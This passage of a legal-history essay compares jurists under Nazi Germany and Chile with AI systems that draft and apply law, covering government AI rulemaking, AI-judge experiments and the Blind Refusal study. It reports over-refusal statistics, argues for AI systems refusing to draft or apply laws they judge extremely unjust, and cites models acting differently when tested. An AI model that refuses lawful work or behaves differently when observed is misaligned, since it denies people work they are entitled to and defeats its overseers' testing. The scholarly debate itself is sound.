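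His example suggests three conditions for staying:

- The jurist has a real power to protect particular people, and uses it.
- He does not have to commit grave wrongs against others to keep that power.
- He has settled what he will refuse to do, and he refuses when the order comes.

Bilsky and Davidson (2021), in *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, object that Luban's approach focuses too much on the individual and leaves out the structure that person works in. This is a useful correction, because a hundred judges may each save a few people while together making the courts look normal. A jurist therefore also has to consider how his presence helps the system.

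Eduard Tigges, president of Berlin's highest regional court, tried to stop SA attacks on his Jewish colleagues and protested to the Prussian justice minister. He resigned in April 1933, when the ministry took further measures against Jewish judges and lawyers. By then he could no longer protect the people he was responsible for, so he had no reason to stay. But one man's departure did little to hinder the regime. When the judges of Norway's Supreme Court resigned together in December 1940, they told the whole country that the occupation government was illegitimate. Resignation achieves most when it is public and collective. Otherwise it may only let the regime choose successors, as it could when two moderates left Chile's drafting commission in 1977.

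Hans Calmeyer, a German lawyer in the occupation administration of the Netherlands, stayed in his post and used it to reduce harm. He ruled on disputed cases of Jewish descent, accepted and even encouraged false certificates, and saved several thousand people from deportation by classifying them as non-Jewish. He had real power and used it at some risk to himself. The condition about wrongs against others is harder to meet, because he also rejected applications, which left those people exposed to deportation. His defenders can answer that approving everyone would have ended the scheme. This is a genuine lesser-evil argument, since the refusals helped to keep a rescue going.

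Hans Latza, who headed the SS court in occupied Norway, is harder to judge. He said that he had delayed cases until the police dropped them, and had persuaded his superiors that more than a hundred Norwegians captured in Allied uniform were prisoners of war who could not be executed. He gave these accounts while facing war crimes charges, of which Norway's Supreme Court acquitted him. His court was notorious for its death sentences. Graver accepts much of his story but warns that such men had strong reasons to make their record look better afterwards. Acts that broke the regime's rules, such as forging a certificate or destroying a file, are better evidence than claims of private reluctance, because a loyal official had no motive to commit them.

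Bernhard Lösener, the interior ministry's adviser on Jewish matters, stayed in his post and helped to write the Nuremberg Laws. He later claimed to have fought secretly against the persecution of Jews. He pressed for a narrow definition of who counted as a Jew, which left out many people with two Jewish grandparents. The dispute over that group was still unresolved when the war ended, and most of its members in Germany survived. Graver leaves open whether they survived because of officials or because Nazi leaders feared public anger.

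Even if Lösener deserves some of the credit, he fails the condition about wrongs against others. The definition that protected some people also gave every registry office and police station the criteria for persecuting others. A judge who mitigates can treat the next case differently, but a drafter's text stays in use in offices he never sees, as Lösener's did after he left his post in 1943.

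## How AI systems now draft and apply law, and how they treat unjust rules

Governments have started to give some of the work of ministry lawyers and judges to language models. These are AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that have learned from large amounts of text to write answers to requests, called prompts. The governments promise that a person will approve whatever a model drafts, but they have said less about how closely that person will read it.

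### Drafting statutes and regulations

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a plan to use AI to help make laws. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. It would track the daily effects of laws and regularly suggest amendments. The government set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in the cabinet's secretariat to build the system, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent.

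The government published a white paper on the system at Davos in January 2026, written with the technology company Presight and the consulting firm PwC. The state news agency WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a live digital copy of the country's legal system that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. The white paper describes AI as an assistant to legislators and leaves the decision at every critical point to humans. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that Al Hammadi, the minister who runs the cabinet's secretariat, promised at Davos that humans would keep responsibility and authority.

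In November 2026 the system was still in development. Al Hammadi hoped to open it the next year to federal and local authorities, legislators and legal specialists, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). It would look for gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. In her view, if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) processes and issues trade licences, for example, the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and contest a wrong or biased decision. Such cases may soon be common, because the cabinet wants to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years (Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*).

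Most of this information comes from the government or state-owned media and describes intentions. The 70 per cent figure was still a target in November 2026. The country's parliament has only an advisory role, so the specialists who check a draft work for the government that wants the law.

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation, which writes safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and railways, showed more than 100 employees how Gemini could draft such rules. ProPublica, which reviewed internal records and interviewed six staff members, reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

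At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues "good enough" would do. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that his department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

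Employees worried that mistakes could cause injuries and deaths. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch them.

The department's own AI policy, dated August 2026, addresses part of this concern by requiring a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate any AI results used in a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation (2026)). Parts of the department can ask for a waiver if they have a compelling business reason. The transport secretary signed the published order, but its effective date is still written as "July XX, 2026", so a signed text has not necessarily been proofread.

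Under the same policy, the department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first copy any official records into the proper archive, but someone has to recognize them in time. Scholars could work out who had wanted what in the Enabling Act and in Chile's constitution because cabinet drafts and commission minutes survived. When a model drafts a rule, its prompts may be the nearest equivalent to those documents.

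American courts can overturn a regulation if the agency can't show the reasoning that led to it. Former federal officials have warned that rules written with AI run this risk (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026), and Newhouse reported concerns that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). The transportation department also uses AI to digest the tens of thousands of public comments that a complex rule can attract (Smith, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*, 2026). A model may therefore help write a rule and summarise the public's objections to it.

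### Applying rules to cases

The cancellation of American humanities grants in 2025 shows how a model can apply a rule to real people. Two staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, went to the National Endowment for the Humanities to carry out the president's orders against funding "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". They pasted descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI".

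*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a commentary critical of the administration, describes the results. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. It flagged a film about the 1873 Colfax massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana, because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants.

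In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional because they punished disfavoured ideas and singled out grants for mentioning a race or gender. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context and had not tainted the final decisions. The court took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the model's reasons as its own. The officials had tried to shift responsibility to their software, as jurists after 1945 had tried to shift it to the statute. The saved prompts made the government's motive much easier to prove than usual.

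American judges use language models too, although mostly as assistants. Harvard Law School reported evidence that more judges and lawyers are using AI for tasks such as research and case summaries. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has urged his colleagues to consider whether language models could help them interpret legal texts. A panel at the school, which included Newsom, agreed that a model should not be the final arbiter of a dispute. techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, a repost of an article from The Verge, describes riskier uses, such as predicting how a case will end or asking a model for legal analysis.

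In February 2025 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a parked car for over an hour in 98-degree heat (37 degrees Celsius), because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog had shown signs of distress. The government argued that common knowledge could fill the gap, and one judge used ChatGPT in discussing whether it could (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT* (2025)). The judges decided the case and signed their opinions, so readers can see what the model contributed and disagree with it.

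For years, some American judges have consulted older software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2016 ProPublica found that such scores predicted violent crime poorly and rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, even after allowing for criminal history.

### Language models in the judge's seat

Researchers have also asked models to decide cases themselves. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes trial before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent or departed from it.

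Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but sympathy had influenced the professional judges. Posner and Saran rewrote the prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, with little success. They called GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, meaning one who sticks to the legal rules.

They later tested GPT-5, a newer model, against 61 federal judges in a case about a passenger hurt while getting a lift from a friend. They varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law set a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the result the researchers counted as correct every time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Posner has presented both experiments in a lecture (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare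 to Human Ones?*).

GPT-4o behaved rather like the rule-bound judge whom Radbruch blamed for Hitler's courts, but the experiment doesn't show what the model would do with an unjust law. A defendant's likeable character is usually irrelevant to his guilt, and a judge who ignores it may be doing his job well. Neither experiment included a statute that a decent judge would hesitate to apply.

Whether this strictness is a weakness depends on how judges use their freedom. Rapoport, in a column written with a federal judge, highlighted Posner and Saran's point that one strength of human judges is their ability to depart from rules. Lothar Kreyssig would be a good example. But most German judges who departed from the statutes did so to punish the regime's enemies more harshly, and a formalist model would have applied the word "publicly", which Nazi courts ignored.

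Other experiments suggest that models are less rigid than the label implies. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes five experiments in which at least some models, much like people, weighed both the wording and the purpose of a rule when judging whether somebody had broken it. Considering a rule's purpose helps when that purpose is decent, but the Nazi law of June 1935 also relied on a statute's basic idea.

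A model's legal judgments also depend on how the user sets it up. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political outlooks in controversial American criminal cases, and collected 432,000 decisions. The juror's assigned outlook strongly affected the severity of the verdict, and emotional appeals by the defendant sometimes backfired. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026), who favour using models in contract cases, cite work by the law professor Jonathan Choi showing that models' legal judgments vary with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. A government that wanted severe verdicts could therefore try to get them by changing the prompt instead of replacing judges.

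Advocates may be able to sway a model too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far advocates' skill changes a model's ruling. They took 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had stronger and weaker models argue the two sides. In their view, a good judge must be open to persuasion without simply following the better advocate.

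### The Blind Refusal study

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested what models do when someone asks for help breaking a bad rule. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Blind refusal is a model's refusal to help break a rule regardless of whether the rule deserves to be followed.

The researchers wrote definitions of reasons why a rule might not deserve to be obeyed, and had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 short requests for help based on them. The requests fall into five families:

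- **Control:** the rule is fair and the authority legitimate, so a model should not help to evade it.
- **Illegitimate authority:** whoever made the rule seized power or went beyond its powers.
- **Defective content:** the rule itself is indefensible, arbitrary, obsolete or grossly unfair.
- **Unfair application:** a reasonable rule is enforced selectively or retroactively, or without any appeal.
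- **Justified exception:** the rule is sound, but this person has a compelling reason to break it, such as conscience or an emergency.

They combined these families with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments and military commanders to landlords and clubs. Automated checks removed requests in which the injustice was debatable or the proposed method, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse. Two human reviewers each approved 98 per cent of a sample of 200.

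The team then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5.4 also classified all the answers, including its own, without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as help only if it gave practical advice on getting round the rule. All other answers counted as refusals, including sympathetic ones that suggested filing a complaint or consulting a lawyer.

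Models helped in 24.6 per cent of the cases with a bad rule and in 4.2 per cent of the control cases. They helped most often in cases of illegitimate authority (32.9 per cent) and least often in cases of justified exceptions (22.7 per cent). In one case, two models received the same request for help from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship, and one gave useful advice while the other refused.

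The quality of the rule therefore made some difference, but less than the choice of model. The GPT-5.4 models helped in 7.7 to 10.8 per cent of the bad-rule cases, and letting the main model reason at length did not raise its rate. Grok 4 helped in 58 per cent of the bad-rule cases but also in 33.5 per cent of the control cases, so it was largely just more permissive. Pattison and colleagues rated Gemini and Claude best at taking the legitimacy of a rule into account, but no model both helped often against bad rules and firmly refused to undermine good ones.

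The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5 per cent of the bad-rule cases, compared with 4.5 per cent of the controls. The 57.5 per cent figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the grading model reported such discussion in answers where they saw none. More than half of the refusals contained such a discussion. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about legitimacy but that this reasoning has little effect on whether they help.

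The danger of some requests explains part of the result. The researchers flagged 57.4 per cent of the bad-rule requests as needing information that could be dangerous in itself, for example about computer security. Models still refused 59.6 per cent of the remaining requests. The grading model also noted a separate harm, such as physical danger or legal trouble for the user, in about 70 per cent of the unhelpful answers. The researchers think this figure is too high, and the human reviewers' checks support them. But if even half of those marks are right, about a third of the refusals had some reason besides the rule itself.

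The models also had only the user's account and could not question the landlord or read the regulation, though the checks ensured that each story, if true, described an obvious injustice. Some caution towards a one-sided account is sensible, and the study doesn't distinguish it from deference to the rule. The study also didn't include rules whose justice is disputed, which are common in real life.

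Every request in the study came from a person who had to live under the rule, which is the most important limit on comparing the models with jurists. The jurists of Nazi Germany and Chile wrote rules or applied them to others, and Pattison and colleagues did not ask any model to do that. Their results fit opposite guesses about how a model would respond. If models refuse out of deference to whoever made the rule, they would probably also help a government write and enforce a bad one. If they refuse whatever resembles the harmful requests in their training, they might reject a statute that openly persecutes people but still draft the same statute in neutral language.

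An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking the same models to draft an unjust rule, write the circular explaining it and decide individual cases under it, with fair rules as controls. The humanities grants offer limited real-life evidence, from one product and one question. ChatGPT sorted the grants by a criterion that a court later found unconstitutional. It was asked only whether a grant related to DEI, and the question did not mention that DOGE would use the answers to cancel funding. A judge who applied the 1941 ordinance against Poles and Jews could read its purpose in the text, but an official can give a model one small step of such a task and leave out the purpose.

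## What the judgments imply for AI systems that draft or apply law

A government that uses AI systems for legal work also decides, deliberately or by default, what those systems will do with an unjust law. Legal scholars have begun to propose rules for this, mostly with democracies in mind, so the German and Chilean cases are a hard test of those rules. The judges and philosophers who argued about those cases never wrote about AI, so all claims below about what they would say of a machine are inferences from what they said about people.

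### Law-following AI and legal alignment

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It calls an agent an "AI henchman" if the agent breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal, the person or office that gives it instructions, and it expects to get away with it. The paper proposes that agents stay loyal to their principals but refuse illegal acts, and that a government should have to show that an agent does this before using it in sensitive work. Agents should above all obey the core of constitutional and criminal law and the basic rules on civil wrongs. How far the duty should reach beyond that remains open.

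Part of their argument is that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. If AI henchmen did their work, the leader would no longer need their consent.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to moral values as the limit on what an agent will do, because companies would otherwise choose the values. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics took this as proof that companies were building their own politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, since elected representatives make it and independent courts review it. They concede that law-following agents "would not be angels", because many immoral acts are legal and the law sometimes compels immoral ones, and they leave room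 for agents to reason about morality. But their argument depends on how the law was made and reviewed, and Hitler's cabinet issued its statutes without a free parliament to pass them or independent courts to review them.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a wider field. They use "legal alignment" to mean designing AI systems to obey legal rules, interpret rules the way lawyers do, and borrow legal structures such as an agent's duty to stay within its authority. They treat obeying the law as a minimum that can't make a system ethical by itself. O'Keefe is one of the seventeen authors, as is Seth Lazar, who also worked on the Blind Refusal study.

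They go further than the law-following proposal on unjust law. They consider laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and conclude that "a robustly aligned AI system will not comply with such laws". They find other cases less clear, such as a tax that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged in court. They also warn that a system that chooses which laws to follow could make the law more uncertain, apply it unequally and eventually erode the rule of law. They suggest aligning systems with the human rights protected by international law as a possible solution.

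### Objections to the proposals

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, but doubts that aligning them to law is better than aligning them to values. Laws can lag behind society, embody the biases of dominant groups and conflict between countries. She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of a law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. To follow the spirit, it has to work out what the law is for, which requires the moral and social judgment that aligning it to law was meant to make unnecessary.

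Her dilemma is worse under a dictatorship, where the spirit of a law may be the problem. Nazi courts followed the purpose of the statute on undermining morale when they condemned people for talking at home, and a literal reading would have saved those people. But a literal reading of the 1941 ordinance against Poles and Jews would have protected nobody, so a rule in favour of literal reading would help only where a regime's statutes are milder than its practice.

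An older objection came from a commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, the 2022 forum post in which O'Keefe first set out the idea. The commenter argued that if a law is obviously good in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This seems too optimistic about whose preferences the AI would follow. The law against murder is obviously good, but Hitler wanted people killed in the summer of 1934, and an AI that followed his preferences would have broken that law.

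A more serious difficulty is that law-following agents would presumably have behaved in 1933 as Arnold Brecht thought German officials did. They would have obstructed a general who marched on Berlin, but carried out the laws that the cabinet made under the Enabling Act. The proposal therefore protects a country against leaders who break the law to take power, but much less against leaders who change the law first.

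### A norm above the statute

Courts that judged a dictatorship's servants often relied on a norm above its statutes, such as the human rights covenants in the border cases. Human rights treaties are an attractive standard for AI systems too, because they are written in advance, many states have accepted them, and the company that builds the system doesn't have to invent its own. A system today could have a written standard that German judges lacked in 1941, when no general human rights treaty existed.

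The text of the law is not enough to guide an AI system, because the outcome depends on whose reading of it the system adopts. Chile's courts took about two decades to read the 1978 amnesty in light of the Geneva Conventions, which already bound the country. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two methods. A system could rely on its own judgment of what the law requires, but it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Or it could predict how a court would decide. They find prediction more appealing because it ties the system to a human authority, and they would forbid the system to base its prediction on bribing or intimidating the judges.

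Under a dictatorship, predicting court decisions seems a worse method than interpreting the statutes independently. A system that correctly predicted the decisions of Chile's Supreme Court in the early 1980s would have closed disappearance cases without an investigation. One that predicted German court decisions in 1943 would have classed a husband's remark to his wife as public. A system that interpreted the statutes independently might have avoided both errors. Designers could instruct a predictive system to disregard courts that have lost their independence, but the system would then have to judge which courts those are.

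The executive's own reading of the law poses a similar problem. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute could require government agents to refuse to follow one, but leave the question open. The answer matters because a system that must accept the ruler's reading of the law cannot protect anyone from the ruler. Hans Frank's guidelines of 1936 put judges in that position by instructing them to read all law in the light of Hitler's statements.

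Designers also have to decide which country's law a system follows. Kolt and colleagues say the choice could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the affected people live. If it depends on where the system is used, a system in a dictatorship follows the dictatorship's statutes. If it depends on where the developer is based, people can be subject to foreign law they had no say in. Following treaties that both countries have ratified would avoid part of this conflict.

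### The threshold

Under Radbruch's default, most unjust statutes remain law, which resolves some of the cases that Kolt and colleagues leave open. A tax that impoverishes most people would be bad law, but still law, and an AI system should calculate it correctly. Kolt and colleagues also ask about a tax that falls mainly on a minority too weak to defend itself in elections. Under Radbruch's formula, whether that tax is law depends on how severe the harm is and whether the lawmaker meant to single out the minority.

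The system's task probably determines which of Radbruch's two clauses is easier to use. A system that decides cases usually has the statute and the case file. From these it can tell that the act was a hostile remark and the penalty is death, which are the facts relevant to the intolerability clause. The disavowal clause depends on the lawmaker's intention, which may appear in neither document.

A drafting system, unlike a postwar court, has no cases yet and can only guess how severe the effects will be. But an official who wants a text that targets one group has to convey this to the system, so the instructions may state the purpose that a court would have to find in cabinet minutes. When they do, the disavowal clause is unusually easy to apply. An official can still defeat it by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps or by giving a false reason.

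A crude version of the disavowal clause would also block legitimate rules. West Germany's constitution singled out people whom the Nazis had stripped of citizenship so that they could reclaim it. A system that refused to draft any rule naming a group would have refused that one. The system would need to check whether a rule takes protection away from the group or gives it back.

Designers could replace Radbruch's vague word "intolerable" with a list, such as killing people for their descent, enslaving them, or detaining them with no access to a judge. A list is easier to test and harder for a cautious company to stretch to other cases. But a hostile lawmaker could also use it to see exactly what to avoid writing.

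### Who may set a statute aside

Kolt and colleagues' warning about systems that choose which laws to follow resembles Radbruch's objection to letting every judge declare statutes void. A system can heed that warning and still refuse to apply a law. Kreyssig forbade the transfer of his wards without repealing any law. A system could likewise decline to process a case, state its reason, and pass the file to a named official, who would have to decide and sign. The statute would stay in force until a court or parliament dealt with it.

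This works only while there are still people who can take over the file. If one system handles a whole field of law and the staff have gone, its refusal in effect repeals the law without a vote. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a related danger in the courts. If a single district judge could change how every law-following agent reads a law, one judge's mistake or odd philosophy would affect all the agents at once, and people would try hard to influence that judge. They suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes first. The same reasoning counts against letting one company alone write the exception for extreme injustice.

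A legislature could instead describe in advance, while the country is still free, the kinds of law that no government AI system may apply, much as Germany's statute of 1998 listed Nazi laws after the fact. A later dictatorship could abolish the list, as Hitler abolished the Reichsrat even though the Enabling Act protected it. Technical locks have the same weakness. O'Keefe and colleagues mention computer chips that run only agents certified as law-following, but a regime that controlled the certifying body could decide which agents are certified. Such measures might still delay a regime and make its breach of the rules visible.

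### Drafting and applying

A rule against illegal acts has little effect on drafting, because writing even a wicked bill is rarely illegal. Schlegelberger's proposals for the 1941 ordinance broke no statute then in force. A law-following agent in his ministry might have refused to forge a judgment but still written the ordinance.

Kolt and colleagues worry about AI systems that help make law because laws lose legitimacy if people no longer make them, a system may be unable to provide the public explanations that lawmaking requires, and AI systems could end up writing the rules that govern AI systems. They suggest limiting the role of AI and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans. That answers the concern about legitimacy, but it would not have prevented the 1941 ordinance, which humans proposed, wrote and signed.

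Legal certainty, the main argument for applying unjust statutes, is also a weaker argument for drafting them, because nobody relies on a bill that has not been written yet. A system that drafts law can therefore refuse over a lesser injustice than a system that decides cases.

However, elected legislators are entitled to make laws that a software company dislikes. If the company's AI system refuses to draft a bill, this is an inconvenience when the legislators' staff can write it themselves, but when a ministry has let its lawyers go, the company's rules limit what parliament can enact. This is a good reason to keep human drafters, and to confine refusals to texts that deliberately strip a group of basic protection.

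### Where the comparison with jurists fails

Fear and ambition explain part of what jurists did, and an AI system has no career, pension or life to lose. It wouldn't need Kreyssig's courage to refuse. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that fear of prosecution or a lawsuit also keeps officials within the law, and an AI system lacks that restraint too. Its conduct would depend on its training and instructions, which have roughly the effect that sympathy with the regime and hope of promotion had in the courts. A regime could change them much faster than it could purge a judiciary, or switch to a more obedient model.

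Hernandez Delgado adds that a system may only appear to obey the law, a risk she calls "performative compliance". She cites experiments in which models recognised that researchers were testing them and adjusted their behaviour. A government could therefore certify a system that behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

Using AI systems also reduces the number of people involved. If a single system had done the work of Germany's guardianship judges, either every ward would have had an objector like Kreyssig or none would. A well-designed system could achieve more than any judge did, but a badly designed one would remove the few exceptions, such as the Cologne judges who released the monks in 1936. Fuller enforcement can also make a law harsher without any change in its text. Kolt and colleagues note that legislators write laws expecting only partial enforcement. Nazi courts depended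 heavily on informers to learn of private remarks, while a system that reads messages could report every such remark in them.

Punishment is the hardest part to apply to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same, the prisoner may have nobody to sue under American law as they describe it.

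One remedy is to let victims claim against the AI system itself. Hernandez Delgado points to Spain, where investment funds and associations of apartment owners can hold assets and pay fines although they are not legal persons. An AI agent could have a similar pool of money, and a regulator could withdraw its licence to use computing power. The money would compensate victims, but neither measure would settle who was to blame. The offence of perversion of law requires a judge who knew what he was doing, and courts have no accepted way to determine what a machine knew.

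The question is therefore whether the people who build, buy and instruct the system are responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues list possible duties for those who develop, possess, deploy or use agents, and Kolt and colleagues state that building a system to comply with the law does not absolve its developer or user. The German doctrine of indirect perpetration, which the Bamberg court used against the informer, seems to fit an official who uses an AI system to do wrong. It fits better than it did in her case, because a machine cannot itself be guilty. The developer is further from the act, and his guilt would depend on what he knew about the buyer and how the system would be used.

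Discrimination could be easier to prove in an AI system's decisions than it was in judges' rulings. A court could give a stored system the same case with the nationality changed from Polish to German, which it can't do with a judge. It could repeat the test many times, since such systems don't always give the same answer. This requires somebody to have kept the exact version and its instructions. The privilege that made it so hard to convict German judges should not extend to people prosecuted over an AI system's decisions. It existed to protect judicial independence, and a system is not independent if its owner can rewrite its instructions.

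Companies may defend selling to a repressive government as the lesser evil, arguing that it would otherwise buy a less careful system. As with Schlegelberger's defence, this might be true and still not excuse particular acts. A company would have to meet the same conditions as a jurist who stays in his post, including deciding in advance what its system will refuse.

### Three tasks under three designs

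Suppose that a government gives an AI system three tasks. It must draft an ordinance like that of 1941, with a separate and far harsher criminal law for two peoples. It must draft articles like Chile's transitory provisions, which keep the ruler in office for eight more years. And it must decide looting cases under a harsh penal law that applies to everyone and allows either prison or death. The results depend on the design:

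| Task | Follow all enacted law | Follow it except in extreme injustice | Refuse some drafting, apply existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinance against two peoples | Drafts and later applies it | Refuses to apply it, and to draft it if the exception covers drafts | Refuses to draft it, but applies it once someone else has written it |
| Longer term for the ruler | Drafts it | Drafts it | Refuses only if its rules name this case |
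| Looting cases | Applies the law | Applies it, unless death is mandatory for every theft | Applies the law |

Radbruch would say that the ordinance is not law, so nobody could plead that the system had only followed the law. He would blame the officials who ordered the text and signed the sentences. Hart would call the ordinance valid, condemn the same officials morally, and want an openly retroactive statute before the state punished them. He would also have reason to blame whoever built a system that can never treat a law as too evil to obey. The American tribunal that convicted Schlegelberger would probably hold the ministry's officials responsible too. Fuller associated wicked regimes with careless drafting, but his tests would catch less than before, because a capable model can make a law of persecution clear, consistent and prospective.

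A system that refuses to write the ordinance but applies it afterwards does very little good, though it looks scrupulous, because the regime needs only one human drafter before the system can process every case. This design also rests on the jurists' own defence, that applying valid law is neutral work. The 1956 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice might have let everyone involved go free, since the machine has no guilty knowledge and the official can say he trusted it. Under the court's 1995 approach, an official who signed sentences under the ordinance would find it much harder to claim that he had not noticed the injustice.

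If the system makes an exception for extreme injustice, its designers must say whether the exception covers drafting as well as applying law. Otherwise the system could draft the ordinance and then refuse to apply it. Hart would also want the system, when it refuses, to say that the ordinance is law and that it will not help, because claiming the ordinance was never law would hide the moral choice.

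The German standards are as little use on the question of a ruler's term as they were for Chile's drafters. A system that follows all enacted law gives some protection, because it should refuse to treat a ruler as president after his term has expired unless the constitution has been properly amended. It gives no protection against a junta that has claimed the power to make constitutions, if the officials around it accept that claim.

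Always refusing to draft such articles would also block legitimate reforms, since a democracy may lengthen a president's term by a fair vote. Whether a vote is fair depends on facts outside the text, such as whether parties are legal and voter registers exist. The system could draft the articles and state that they exempt the sitting ruler from the ban on re-election. Blame would be political and would fall on those who ordered the articles, if their instructions to the system survive.

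In the looting cases, all three designs apply the law, and most of the postwar standards would accept that. Radbruch's default keeps such a statute in force, and Hart would call it valid law. But the statute gives no rule for choosing between prison and death. Telling a system to follow the law therefore leaves the most important decision to its training or other instructions, and whoever sets those makes sentencing policy for the whole country.

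If the system selected the death penalty for trivial thefts, or mostly for foreigners, the sentences would be intolerably disproportionate and the Federal Court of Justice's 1995 criteria would apply. The person who wrote or approved the instructions would be to blame, as would the officials who kept signing the sentences after the pattern became visible. With thousands of sentences from one system, the pattern should be visible early.

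Of the three designs, the one with an exception for extreme injustice is best for these tasks, provided that the exception also covers drafting and sets a lower threshold there. A system built this way refuses to draft or apply the ordinance and does not interfere with the ordinary criminal law. It does not stop a ruler from extending his term, and it depends on people who can review its refusals without fear of the government that asked for the work.
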